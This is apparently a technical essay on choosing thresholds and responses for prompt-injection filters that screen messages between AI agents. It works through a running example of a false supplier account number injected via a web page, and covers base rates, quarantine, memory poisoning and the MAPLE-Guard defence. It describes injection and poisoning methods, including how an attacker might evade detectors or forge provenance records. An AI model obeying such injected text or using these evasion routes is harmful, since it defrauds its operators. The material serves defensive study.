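A ratio below 1 means that users would be better off without the filter. At a threshold of 0.999, one version of the filter had a recall of 73.8% and a precision of 99.4%. It caught about 355 spam messages, missed 126 and blocked two legitimate messages. Because each blocked legitimate message counts as much as 999 missed spam messages, the filter's weighted error total is 2 × 999 + 126 = 2,124, more than four times the total of 481 without a filter. The ratio is therefore 481 / 2,124, or about 0.23.

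The best versions reached a ratio of 5.66 with λ at 1 and 3.94 with λ at 9. With λ at 999, the ratio rose above 1 only when the filter used exactly 300 words as evidence and blocked no legitimate mail. Androutsopoulos and colleagues doubted that an operator could find such an exact setting in practice. They concluded that the filter was not safe enough for deleting mail but was useful if senders had a way to recover from a block.

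Quarantine also allows a legitimate message to be recovered, which lowers the cost of a false hold. For the freezer firm, a false hold costs €30 and a missed attack costs €2,700, so λ is about 0.011, far below any value in the table. A threshold of 0.9 or 0.999 that makes sense for email could therefore be much too high for an agent that can spend money.

### Why most quarantined messages can be legitimate

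The cost rule applies to one message at a time. To predict what the whole quarantine will contain, an operator also needs the base rate, b. If r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The first term is the share of all messages that are attacks and get flagged. The second is the share that are legitimate and get flagged. As attacks become rarer, the first term shrinks and the second grows slightly, even though the filter has not changed.

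Gosmar and Dahl tested two judges. The better one, Gemma, had a recall of 0.838 and a false-positive rate of 0.114 on a set of messages, half of which were attacks. The table applies those rates to sets with a smaller share of attacks.

| Base rate | Precision | Legitimate messages held for each attack caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 45% | 1.2 |
| 2% | 13% | 6.7 |
| 1% | 7% | 13.5 |
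| 0.1% | 0.7% | 136 |

Even if Gemma caught every attack, its precision at a base rate of 1% would rise only from about 7% to 8%. To make half the quarantined messages attacks, the operator would have to cut the false-positive rate from 11.4% to about 0.85%. The rate may be lower in ordinary work, but it would have to be about 13 times lower to reach that target.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this argument to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to judge a test by its accuracy and ignore the rarity of what it is meant to detect. The paper's opening example is a medical test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

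He then imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. Two break-ins occur each day, and each leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a more realistic recall of 70% and the same false-positive rate, the share falls to 58%.

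Axelsson also considered a limit of 100 false alarms a day. He treated every ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day, so a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 reaches that limit. At most two of the resulting 102 alarms, or about 2%, would be real, and he expected that nobody would take the alarms seriously at that point. He assumed the traffic figures and the staff's reaction rather than measuring them, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector of rare events.

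Under the cost rule, low precision can be acceptable if whoever reviews the quarantine recognises the attacks. At a base rate of 1%, Gemma would hold 13.5 legitimate messages for every attack it caught. At €30 each, those holds would cost the freezer firm about €405, much less than losing a €2,700 deposit. But an employee who has released thirteen harmless messages in a row may release the fourteenth without reading it. If that message is an attack, the firm pays for the review and still loses the deposit.

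*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same problem for security staff. Acting on every alarm is expensive when intruders are rare, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time" policies for responding to alarms. Waiting seems less suitable when an agent can act on the first bad message within seconds, unless the filter holds the message in the meantime.

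### When a lower threshold is worth it

Gosmar and Dahl tested each of their two judges at its original thresholds and at lower ones chosen to maximise F1. The table applies the rates measured on their held-out messages to 10,000 messages, including 100 attacks.

| Setting | Attacks held | Attacks missed | Legitimate messages held | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, original | 40 | 60 | 158 | 20% |
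| Qwen3, lowered | 69 | 31 | 406 | 15% |
| Gemma, original | 85 | 15 | 970 | 8% |
| Gemma, lowered | 89.5 | 10.5 | 1,376 | 6% |

In the table, lowering Gemma's thresholds catches 4.5 more attacks and holds 406 more legitimate messages. The change is worth making only if missing one attack does more harm than holding about 90 legitimate messages (406 / 4.5).

F1, by contrast, makes lowering the thresholds look like an improvement. On the held-out messages, 52% of which were attacks, it raised Gemma's F1 from 0.876 to 0.885. The lower thresholds caught 12 more attacks and added 10 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed attack and a false alarm are about equally harmful. Androutsopoulos and colleagues had rejected the F-measure, the family of scores that includes F1, because its weighting is hard to relate to the harm each mistake does.

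An operator can work out the break-even point for any two settings. If the lower threshold adds Δr to recall and Δf to the false-positive rate, it is worth using when

C_M / C_F > (Δf / Δr) × (1 − b) / b

The last part, (1 − b) / b, is the number of legitimate messages for each attack. It is 49 at a base rate of 2%, 99 at 1% and 999 at 0.1%. The break-even point for Gemma's lower thresholds is therefore about 45 false holds at a base rate of 2% and about 910 at 0.1%. For the freezer firm, where a miss costs as much as 90 false holds and 2% of messages are attacks, the lower thresholds would be better. If attacks were half as common, the two settings would cost the firm almost the same.

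The same calculation can guide the choice of judge. At a base rate of 1%, the cheapest of the four settings changes as a miss becomes more expensive:

| Cost of a miss, in false holds | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Less than 4 | No filter |
| 4 to 8 | Qwen3, original thresholds |
| 8 to 35 | Qwen3, lowered thresholds |
| 35 to 90 | Gemma, original thresholds |
| More than 90 | Gemma, lowered thresholds |

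So the judge with the lower F1 is the better choice for a firm where a typical miss does as much harm as 20 false holds. Gemma would catch 16 more attacks per 10,000 messages, but it would also hold over 560 more legitimate messages.

These boundaries are rough. The figure of 90 is based on only 12 extra attacks and 10 extra false alarms, so the true value could easily be half or double that. The table also leaves out the cost of running each judge and the time each message waits for a verdict.

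### Setting a recall target or an alarm budget

Some operators cannot estimate the cost of a missed attack. A leaked customer file, for instance, might have no consequences or might lead to a lawsuit. These operators can instead set a minimum recall, such as 80%, and choose the highest threshold that reaches it. Recall does not depend on the base rate, so the threshold remains valid if attacks become rarer or more common, provided that the attacks themselves stay similar. But the operator needs a representative set of attacks to measure recall, and this method does not limit false alarms.

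An alarm budget is based on how many messages staff can review. If employees can review 200 messages a day, the operator sets the threshold so that the filter flags about 200. The operator can do this with a sample of normal traffic and no examples of attacks, because nearly all the flagged messages will be legitimate when attacks are rare. But the operator doesn't learn how many attacks get through.

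A review budget and a recall target can be impossible to meet together. If a company's agents exchange 10,000 messages a day and 100 of them are attacks, Qwen3 at its original thresholds would flag 198 messages, within a budget of 200, but would miss 60 of the attacks. Gemma at its original thresholds would flag 1,055 messages, the fewest of any setting tested by Gosmar and Dahl that reached a recall of at least 80%. They tested four settings in all. The company would need about five times as many reviewers, a better filter or a lower recall target.

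Both rules imply a cost for a missed attack, even if nobody has stated one. If the company keeps Qwen3 at its original thresholds, it acts as though a miss costs less than about eight false holds, or roughly €250 at €30 per hold. If each missed attack would actually cost a €2,700 deposit, lowering the thresholds would save about €79,000 a day for about €7,400 in extra false holds, and the company should enlarge its budget. The implied cost is also a useful check on a recall target, since a target of 99% may mean spending more to catch each additional attack than the attack could cost.

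### Screening posts on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network, similar to Reddit, where AI agents post and reply to one another. *When Agents Talk* (2026) collected 228,684 posts from more than 39,500 accounts over seventeen days. A language model helped classify harmful content, and people reviewed high-risk samples by hand. A recall target suits this kind of screening because the filter only selects posts for a person to read, so a false alarm only takes up reading time.

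Suppose a team screens 10,000 posts, 1,000 of which are harmful. A threshold with 80% recall flags 2,500 posts, 800 of them harmful, so its precision is 32%. A lower threshold with 95% recall flags 5,000 posts, 950 of them harmful, so its precision is 19%.

A reviewer would read about three flagged posts to find one harmful post at the higher threshold and about five at the lower one, compared with ten if they picked posts at random. Lowering the threshold finds 150 more harmful posts, but the team has to read 2,500 more posts to find them, or about 17 for each one.

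The same filter would be much less useful for blocking messages. If a company used it to quarantine messages between working agents, 68% to 81% of the quarantined messages would be legitimate, even if one message in ten were an attack. If only 1% of messages were attacks, and recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, the legitimate share would rise to about 96% at the higher threshold and 98% at the lower one.

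The share of harmful posts on a site also does not show how often agents attack one another, because a post can be harmful without trying to take control of its readers. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), another study of Moltbook, separated the two. One set of labels covered everything related to safety, including discussions of consciousness, ethics and defence. A narrower detector searched for patterns typical of specific attacks, such as prompt injection, hidden instructions and data theft. An operator who took a base rate from the broader labels would probably expect far too many attacks and so overestimate the precision of a filter for prompt injections.

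The labels can also be uncertain. If an LLM judge supplies them, a recall of 95% means that the filter found 95% of the posts the judge labeled harmful. Its recall may be higher or lower for the posts that human experts would label harmful. If the judge and the experts disagreed on one post in five, a difference of a few percentage points between two thresholds would mean little.

### Default thresholds

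Many operators will start with the software's default threshold. Elkan points out that standard learning algorithms maximize accuracy and so implicitly use a probability threshold of 0.5. Under the cost rule, that threshold is right only if a false hold and a miss are equally harmful.

Gosmar and Dahl introduce default thresholds of 0.70 for prompt injection and 0.50 for the other risks without assigning a cost to either kind of mistake. If the scores were calibrated probabilities, a threshold of 0.70 would suit an operator for whom a false hold costs 2.3 times as much as a missed injection. Few firms whose agents can make payments would weigh the two mistakes that way. SAIGuard's default k of 3 is not a probability, so the cost rule does not apply to it directly. Unlike these defaults, the spam thresholds of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.999 each follow from a stated cost ratio.

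A default of 0.5 or 0.9 can still be right, depending on the data behind the scores. Suppose a filter is well calibrated on a test set in which half the messages are attacks. Elkan shows how to convert its probabilities to a new base rate, on the assumption that attacks and legitimate messages change only in number and not in content. If s is the score on the test set, the converted probability is

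p = s × b / (s × b + (1 − s) × (1 − b))

The firm can apply its cost threshold to p or convert it to the equivalent threshold for s. The table shows this conversion for the freezer firm, where a miss costs 90 times as much as a false hold.

| Base rate in use | Threshold for the converted probability | Equivalent threshold for the original score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 2% | 0.011 | 0.35 |
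| 1% | 0.011 | 0.52 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.92 |

The firm's costs are the same in every row, yet the right threshold for the original score ranges from almost zero to above 0.9. A vendor that does not know its customers' costs or base rates therefore cannot supply one threshold that suits them all. Customers may not know their base rate either, and it can jump when someone starts targeting them.

The scores from an LLM judge may not be calibrated on any set of messages, so the conversion may not apply to them. Elkan describes a similar problem with naive Bayes, the method used in the spam experiments. Its probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1, although it usually ranks examples in the right order. He recommends finding the threshold by experiment instead of trusting the probabilities. The machine-learning library scikit-learn includes a routine that does this by choosing the threshold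 with the lowest cost under a formula the user supplies. Its documentation applies the routine to credit card fraud, with costs that depend on the amount of each transaction.

For a filter between agents, the operator would run the judge on labelled messages, try many thresholds, and calculate the average cost per message at each one:

cost = b × (1 − r) × C_M + (1 − b) × f × C_F

At a base rate of 0.1%, a firm would need about 100,000 real messages to collect 100 attacks. It could instead measure recall on attacks it wrote itself and the false-positive rate on its ordinary traffic, then combine the two with its best estimate of the base rate, b. The recall figure would be accurate only to the extent that the invented attacks resemble real ones.

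Measuring a very low false-positive rate takes many legitimate messages. If a filter raises no false alarms on 300 of them, its true rate could be as high as about 1%, which would mean 100 false alarms a day in a company that sends 10,000 messages daily. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the operator would need about 3,000 legitimate messages without a false alarm.

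## What counts as a false positive between agents

Measuring a false-positive rate requires deciding which messages are legitimate. A message can count as legitimate because it contains no attack, because delivering it would do no harm, or because its sender had permission to send it. Most everyday messages meet all three standards, but the choice of standard matters for messages that look suspicious, which a filter is most likely to hold.

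Relabelling can change a large part of a test set. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied scanners for agent skills, which are folders of instructions and code that agents download and follow. They judged separately whether a skill's author meant to compromise the user and whether the skill could do damage. One older dataset listed 157 skills as malicious. Yang and colleagues confirmed 95, reclassified 34 as benign and left out the other 28, which were risky without bad intent or had an unclear purpose. Under the new labels, flagging any of the 34 benign skills counts as a false positive.

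A message can also contain an attack without any harmful wording. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a test of harmlessly worded instructions hidden inside ordinary documents. Three detectors gave them average scores between 0.003 and 0.070, so nearly any threshold would let them through. Letting them through is a miss if the filter is meant to find attacks, but it may be the right decision if the filter is only meant to prevent harm. However, a mildly worded message can still do harm, as the false account number in the freezer report shows.

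### Four hard cases

The table shows whether blocking a message would be an error under each standard.

| Message | Legitimate if it contains no attack | Legitimate if it would do no harm | Legitimate if the sender had permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report that quotes an attack | Error, unless a quotation counts as an attack | Error, unless the recipient obeys the quotation | Error |
| Authorised export of customer data | Error | Depends on what happens to the data | Error |
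| Honest report of a wrong account number | Error | Correct block | Error |
| Nine sound findings and one injected sentence | Correct block | Correct block if the recipient would obey the sentence | Error for the report, correct for the sentence |

Suppose the research agent notices the hidden line on the supplier's page and quotes it in a warning to the orchestrator. The warning isn't meant to control anyone, and blocking it would keep it from the agent that is about to pay. But it contains the same words as the attack. People can still label such messages consistently. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) collected 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security, instructions or the behaviour of AI models. Two people independently judged whether 200 of them were harmless and agreed on 199.

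A request to export data is hard to judge from its text, because an order to send the customer list to an outside address could be worded identically whether it came from a manager or a thief. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes 45 simulated attacks, each paired with a harmless version of the task that has to send data somewhere. For example, a customer record is allowed in an internal note but nowhere else. The monitor bases its decision on labels attached by the software that supplies the data, rather than inferring permission from the message.

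A record of permissions helps only if it is complete. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports 22 runs with false alarms from checks on agents' actions. In 15 of them, the user had approved the recipient in ordinary prose, but the list of allowed recipients did not reflect that approval.

An honest error is a false positive under two of the standards but a correct block under the harm standard. Gosmar and Dahl did not count their 100 messages about false or invented facts as legitimate, and Gemma flagged 68 of them. Counting all 100 as legitimate would have raised Gemma's false-positive rate from 11.4% to about 21% (125 out of 600) without changing any of its decisions.

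Blocking the report with one injected sentence counts as one correct block if a test counts messages, but as one correct block and nine false positives if it counts statements. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) built 89 tasks in which the same file or command output contains an instruction the agent needs and another unrelated to its task. For an agent running on GPT-5.4 mini, a defence that cleans incoming text cut the rate at which the agent followed the unrelated instruction from 65% to 3%. But the defence also removed the instruction the agent needed, so task success fell from 36% to 1%.

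A firm that sets its threshold by cost should care most about harm, since sending a deposit to the wrong account loses the same amount whether an attacker or a careless agent supplied the account number. But a classifier that reads only the message often cannot predict harm or check permission. It is fairer to test such a classifier on whether it finds attacks, and the whole system on whether it prevents losses.

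### When instructions are ordinary traffic

Many injection detectors screen web pages, emails and other data that an agent reads. Instructions to the agent are suspicious there because the data is supposed to supply facts. But instructions are normal in messages between agents. For example, a message telling a research agent to "find the best offer under €9,000 and return the payment details" gives the agent its whole task.

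Changes of plan look even more like attacks. If the orchestrator writes "Ignore the previous budget, the limit is now €7,000", the message matches one of Gosmar and Dahl's text rules. Hagag and colleagues' monitor prompt instructs the judge to block requests to deviate from the assigned task and to be especially suspicious of messages between agents that reassign roles. An orchestrator would send such a message to move a subagent from research to checking invoices. In one version of the monitor, the judge receives only that message, so it can't check what the original task was or who is in charge.

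Agents also cannot reliably tell injected instructions from legitimate messages when both arrive through the same text channel, according to *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026). The paper proposes giving each message a cryptographic signature and a record of its origin, which would show that an order came from the orchestrator. It would not show whether the freezer report is safe, because that report does come from the research agent and still contains the attacker's account number.

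*AlignSentinel* (2026) describes a detector with three categories: instructions that conflict with the agent's task, instructions that fit it, and text without instructions. In the paper's own tests, the detector had almost no false positives or missed attacks, and it did better with three categories than when the two harmless ones were merged. Three categories seem to suit traffic between agents better than a choice between "instruction" and "no instruction", but the detector must be given the recipient's real task.

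Instruction-like language causes false alarms in other settings too. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 5.7% on harmless retrieved text, with most errors on material such as technical documentation that describes system commands. Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings behind skill scanners' false alarms and attributed 10% to instruction-like text. One scanner flagged a line telling the agent to start phase 3 without asking the user, which was how that skill moved from one step to the next. Another 36% of the findings involved access to passwords, settings or other local data. One skill that makes phone calls was blocked for sending its access key to the service that had issued it.

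### Trigger words in harmless text

A detector trained on attacks can learn to treat words such as "ignore" as signs of an attack, whatever the rest of the sentence means. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, called the resulting false positives over-defence and built a test set, NotInject, to measure them. They looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in attacks than in harmless text, then used a language model and three human raters to narrow the list. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 339 harmless sentences, 113 each with one, two and three of these words, and people reviewed them.

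All the sentences in NotInject are harmless, but Meta's PromptGuard flagged 99% of them, and ProtectAI v2, a widely used open detector, flagged 43%. Llama Guard 3, also from Meta, flagged 0.3%, but it caught only 28% of the attacks in separate tests. Li and Liu described ProtectAI's result as close to random guessing. That description can mislead, because a filter that flagged nothing would get a perfect score on NotInject.

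Li and Liu also trained their own detector, InjecGuard, later renamed PIGuard. They gave an early version every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it classified as attacks. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless sentences using those words and fragments, and Li and Liu retrained the detector from scratch with those sentences added. Its false-positive rate on NotInject fell from 36% to 13%. Some of that improvement may come from the added sentences resembling the test, since GPT-4o-mini wrote both.

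Newer detectors do much better on NotInject, though some still react to trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the Granite guard model wrongly flagged 1.8% of sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's false-positive rate rose from zero to 3.5%, and LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own model, raised no false alarms.

A detector with a low false-positive rate on NotInject may still flag many harmless prompts elsewhere, because NotInject's sentences were written for the benchmark. Shire and Kim trained a detector that had an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless text there, but it flagged 31% of 872 harmless security-related prompts taken from public collections. Adding harmless examples with attack-like wording to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts written for the benchmark, though many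 remained on the prompts from public collections.

Raising the threshold would not have solved this. In one training run, 32% of the harmless security-related prompts scored at least 0.9, and most of the others scored 0.1 or less. Across five runs, the lowest false-positive rate on the public prompts averaged about 23% when F1 had to stay at 0.95 or higher. A simple list of keyword rules also flagged 23% of the full set, but it caught only 3.5% of attacks in the ordinary test. Shire and Kim chose these prompts because they were about security, so the rates do not predict what a freezer buyer would see. A team of agents that handles security incidents could see rates much closer to these.

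Whether a filter flags a harmless message can depend as much on the message's format as on its words. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran detectors on harmless tool outputs, the text that tools return to an agent. PIGuard gave the confirmation "Password updated." a score of 1.00. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the tool outputs from AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing agents. On a related set that also included outputs from attacked runs, removing the field names around the values cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%. Agents often exchange structured records too, so a filter's error rate on prose may be a poor guide to its error rate on their messages.

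### From one message to a whole task

A low false-positive rate per message can still disrupt most tasks. Suppose a filter wrongly holds each legitimate message with probability f, and its errors are independent. The chance that one message gets through is 1 − f, so the chance of at least one false hold among n messages is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If f is 0.4%, a task with 200 messages has about a 55% chance of at least one false hold. At Gemma's rate of 11.4%, a task with ten messages has about a 70% chance.

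Errors are rarely independent, because messages in the same task tend to share a subject, a format and a sender. If one message about resetting passwords triggers a false alarm, the next one probably will too. If the classifier is deterministic, resending a held message word for word will also produce the same score.

Liu's results provide a check on the formula. He ran the correct tool calls for 97 AgentDojo tasks without any attack and collected 339 outputs, an average of 3.5 per task. He counted a task as blocked if a detector flagged any of its outputs. The predictions in the table use the average number of outputs per task as n.

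| Detector | Outputs flagged | Tasks blocked, predicted | Tasks blocked, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 12% | 12.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |

Prompt Guard 1 raised about 108 false alarms across 52 tasks, while ProtectAI v2 raised about 102 across 67. Prompt Guard 1 blocked fewer tasks despite raising more false alarms because its errors were more concentrated. The formula uses an average task length, so it overstates the share of tasks blocked when lengths vary, which explains part of the gap between prediction and observation.

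The average number of false holds per task is n × f whether or not errors are dependent, but dependence changes how those holds are spread across tasks. At Gemma's rate, ten-message tasks would have 1.14 false holds on average. If the filter always held either all ten messages or none, only 11.4% of tasks would be affected, but those tasks would have every message held.

An overall rate can therefore hide a group of tasks that almost always have a message wrongly held. Suppose one task in ten is security work, where the filter wrongly holds 31% of messages, and the rate elsewhere is 1%. The average rate is 4%, and for tasks of ten messages the formula predicts that about 34% will have at least one false hold. Applying the formula to each group separately gives under 10% of ordinary tasks and almost 98% of security tasks, or about 18% of all tasks.

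## Blocking, quarantine, warnings and rewriting

A threshold determines which messages a filter flags, but the operator also has to decide what happens to the flagged messages. The two choices are linked because, as in the spam experiments, a false alarm does far more harm if the filter deletes the message than if it only marks it.

### Six responses to a flagged message

Suppose the filter flags the freezer report that contains the attacker's account number. The table shows six possible responses.

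| Response | What the orchestrator receives | What happens to the original report |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing, or a notice | The filter destroys it |
| Quarantine | Nothing, or a notice, unless someone releases the report | It stays in storage |
| Warn | The whole report, with a warning attached | It reaches the orchestrator |
| Mask or rewrite | The report without the account number, or a new version of it | It stays behind the filter |
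| Regenerate | A second report from the research agent | It stays behind the filter |
| Isolate the sender | Nothing more from the research agent | It may already have arrived |

People use "blocking" for both deletion and quarantine, which protect the orchestrator equally well. If the filter is wrong, an employee can release a quarantined report but not a deleted one. Quarantine also preserves evidence, so the firm can use the stored report to trace the false account number back to the supplier's page.

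Masking suits a message with one unwanted part that the recipient doesn't need. According to AG2's *Safeguards*, the older version of AG2, a framework for building teams of agents, lets developers either block a flagged message, with a notice in its place, or mask only the sensitive parts. If the freezer firm masked the account number, the orchestrator could still compare prices and delivery times, but it couldn't pay. Rewriting goes further, as when SAIGuard replaces a malicious prompt with a benign one. A language model that does the rewriting has to read the hostile text, and it may change a correct figure by mistake.

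Regeneration works well if someone altered the message in transit, because the original sender can write it again. It would do little for the freezer report, because the research agent would probably open the same page and repeat the same number. Isolating the sender makes sense if that agent is compromised, but it doesn't remove or correct messages that have already arrived.

### When a warning is enough

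A warning does little harm if the message is legitimate, but it stops an attack only if the recipient heeds it. An operator can warn about messages above one risk threshold and hold those above a higher one.

Suppose a needless warning costs the freezer firm €1 because the orchestrator spends time on an extra check, and warnings stop half of the attacks. A false hold still costs €30 and a successful attack €2,700. If p is the probability that a report is an attack, the average costs are:

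deliver: p × 2,700

warn: (1 − p) × 1 + p × 1,350

hold: (1 − p) × 30

A warning is cheaper than plain delivery when p is above 1 / 1,351, or about 0.07%. Holding is cheaper than a warning when p is above 29 / 1,379, or about 2.1%. The firm should therefore warn when p is between those two values and hold the report when p is higher. Without the option of a warning, it would have held every report with p above 1.1%.

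The result depends heavily on how often warnings stop attacks. If they stopped only one in ten, the threshold for holding a report would fall to about 1.2%, and there would be little reason to warn about anything riskier. The calculation also assumes that whoever reviews a held report always recognises an attack.

### Who can release a quarantined message

The sender should not be able to release its own quarantined message, since a compromised agent would release everything. The recipient is also a poor choice, because if the orchestrator has to read the report to decide whether it is safe, the attack has already reached it. The decision should go to a person or a separate program, ideally one with evidence that the filter lacked. For the freezer report, an employee could call the supplier on a number from an old invoice.

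People can be poor reviewers when nearly everything they review is harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent asked them to approve its commands, and partway through each session the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

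If the people reviewing a quarantine did no better than the testers in Anthropic's study, a filter that flagged 84% of attacks would stop only about 11% of them. The real figure could be higher, because the testers were not working on their own projects and so had less reason to be careful, and because quarantine reviewers see only messages that a filter has already flagged. Anthropic also ran the study to support an automatic alternative to human approval. Still, the testers' decline over a session is a good reason to keep the review queue short.

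### What the recipient is told, and for how long

If the filter holds the freezer report without notifying the orchestrator, the orchestrator may wait indefinitely, ask for the report again or use an outdated account number from memory. A notice such as "The research agent's report is awaiting review" lets the orchestrator work on something else. The notice shouldn't quote the suspicious passage, because that would deliver part of the attack. Telling the sender why the message was held helps an honest sender fix a problem, but it also helps a compromised sender reword the message to get past the filter.

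The operator also has to decide what happens if nobody reviews the message in time. If it is released automatically, an attacker only has to wait. Discarding it is safer but loses legitimate work, and a supplier's offer may expire. The firm could instead pass the message to a second reviewer, or cancel the purchase and tell the person who requested it. Automatic release seems reasonable only for messages that can do little harm, such as a report about delivery dates.

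### Failing open or closed

A classifier can crash, respond too slowly or return a sentence where the software expects a number. When this happens, a filter that fails open delivers messages without inspection, while one that fails closed holds them until the classifier works again.

If a company's agents exchange 10,000 messages a day, 100 of them attacks, an hour's outage of the classifier affects about 417 messages, including about four attacks. If the company normally uses Gemma as its judge and an attack costs €2,700, failing closed is cheaper than failing open as long as the delay costs less than about €23 per legitimate message. This calculation assumes the outage is accidental. If an attacker can deliberately overload the classifier, failing open is much more dangerous, because the attacker can choose which message goes through uninspected.

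The company could set different policies for different messages, failing closed for those that contain payment details and failing open for routine questions. It could also fall back on text rules, which would miss many attacks but keep working if the language model behind the judge were unavailable.

### MAPLE-Guard: quarantine in shared memory

A harmful entry in an agent's memory can sit unread for weeks and then affect a task unrelated to the original message. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard with four gates for such entries. The write gate checks an entry when an agent tries to save it. The retrieval gate checks it again before its text goes into an agent's input. The promotion gate controls whether it can move from one agent's private memory to the team's shared memory. The fourth gate applies when another agent tries to reuse a shared entry. This gate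 has no risk threshold of its own and only checks that the entry is active and that the agent has access to it.

A quarantined entry stays in the store but becomes inactive, so the later gates keep it out of every agent's input. The rules specify when to quarantine an entry but not who can release it.

MAPLE-Guard calculates a risk score from eight signals, each between 0 and 1. It uses text patterns and records of where an entry came from, with no language model or trained classifier. Suppose the research agent tries to save the note "The supplier has verified a new account for deposits", and the software has recorded that the text came from an external page through a tool. The table shows how MAPLE-Guard would calculate the score.

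| Signal | Weight | Value for the note | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted origin | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.204 |
| Past transfers and outside observations | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.036 |
| Claims of success, such as "verified" | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.045 |
| Wording that resembles an instruction | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Text that ties a question to a set answer | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Possible trigger phrases | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
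| Many retrieved entries with the same answer | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Distrust of the agent that wrote it | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.295 |

Each entry also has a trust value and a hazard value, which change after each task that uses it. A success raises trust by 0.03 and lowers hazard by 0.02, while a failure lowers trust by 0.05 and raises hazard by 0.05.

The write gate applies these rules in order and stops at the first match:

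1. Reject the entry if it contains text that looks like a password, an access key or another secret.
2. Quarantine it if any of three conditions holds. The total score is at least 0.50 and either the origin signal is at least 0.45 or the transfer signal is at least 0.36. Or the origin signal is at least 0.45 and the entry scores at least 0.25 for claims of success or for set answers. Or its hazard is at least 0.65 and its trust is at most 0.35.
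3. Rewrite it if it resembles an instruction, or if its total score is at least 0.38 and it contains any claim of success or set answer.
4. Allow it otherwise.

The note's total of 0.295 is well below 0.50, but it still goes into quarantine because it combines an untrusted origin with a claim of success. If the attacker left out the word "verified", the total would fall to 0.25 and the write gate would allow the note, assuming its trust and hazard values were unremarkable.

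The promotion gate is stricter. It quarantines any entry with a total score of at least 0.34, a hazard of at least 0.50 or a trust value below 0.62, and any entry marked as coming from an external source. The note without "verified" could therefore stay in the research agent's private memory but not enter the shared memory. The same would happen to a note with the supplier's genuine account number if it came from the same page.

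Xiong and colleagues call one of MAPLE-Guard's actions rewriting, but it is closer to a warning. MAPLE-Guard puts a notice in front of the entry marking it as unverified and leaves the original text in place. It also caps the entry's trust at 0.25 and raises its hazard to at least 0.50, which keeps it out of shared memory unless later updates change those values.

### What MAPLE-Guard achieved

Xiong and colleagues tested the guard on five pairs of tasks and attacks. In each run, eight agents worked on 200 tasks for three rounds, and the attacker controlled three of the agents. The table shows retrieval damage, which is the share of the other five agents' final answers that were wrong and came after the agent had retrieved a poisoned entry. Some of those answers might have been wrong even without the poisoned entry.

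| Task | Qwen3.5, no defence | Qwen3.5, MAPLE-Guard | Gemma 4, no defence | Gemma 4, MAPLE-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 51.4% | 0.3% | 75.1% | 5.8% |
| Questions about long chat histories | 38.2% | 0.9% | 67.8% | 0.7% |
| Choosing actions in apps | 34.7% | 0.2% | 68.8% | 0.0% |
| Common-sense questions | 37.7% | 23.6% | 28.7% | 21.8% |
| Using tools | 20.6% | 4.9% | 84.4% | 56.1% |

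Blocking poisoned entries did not always lead to correct answers. On questions about chat histories, MAPLE-Guard cut damage with Gemma from 67.8% to 0.7%, but the share of tasks that succeeded rose only from 38.2% to 42.3%. When PIGuard, Li and Liu's injection detector, screened retrieved entries, damage was slightly higher at 4.1%, but 55.4% of tasks succeeded. Using both filters raised success to 69.6%, with damage of 1.7%. PIGuard also did much better than MAPLE-Guard on Gemma's tool tasks, where damage was 32.3%.

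On the app tasks with Gemma, filtering only at retrieval allowed damage of 21.6%, while the full guard, which also has gates before and after retrieval, reduced it to 0.1%. In a separate test on chat histories, removing the promotion gate did more harm than removing any other gate. It raised damage from 0.9% to 14.5% and lowered task success from 73.6% to 60.0%.

These results depend on information that a firm might not have. After each task, the guard adjusted trust and hazard based on whether the agents had succeeded, as determined by the benchmark's answer key. Without this feedback, damage on the app tasks rose from 0.1% to 16.3%. The freezer firm might learn that an account number was false only when the real supplier complained, weeks after the payment. The guard also relies on accurate records of each entry's origin, so an attacker who could forge those records might evade it.

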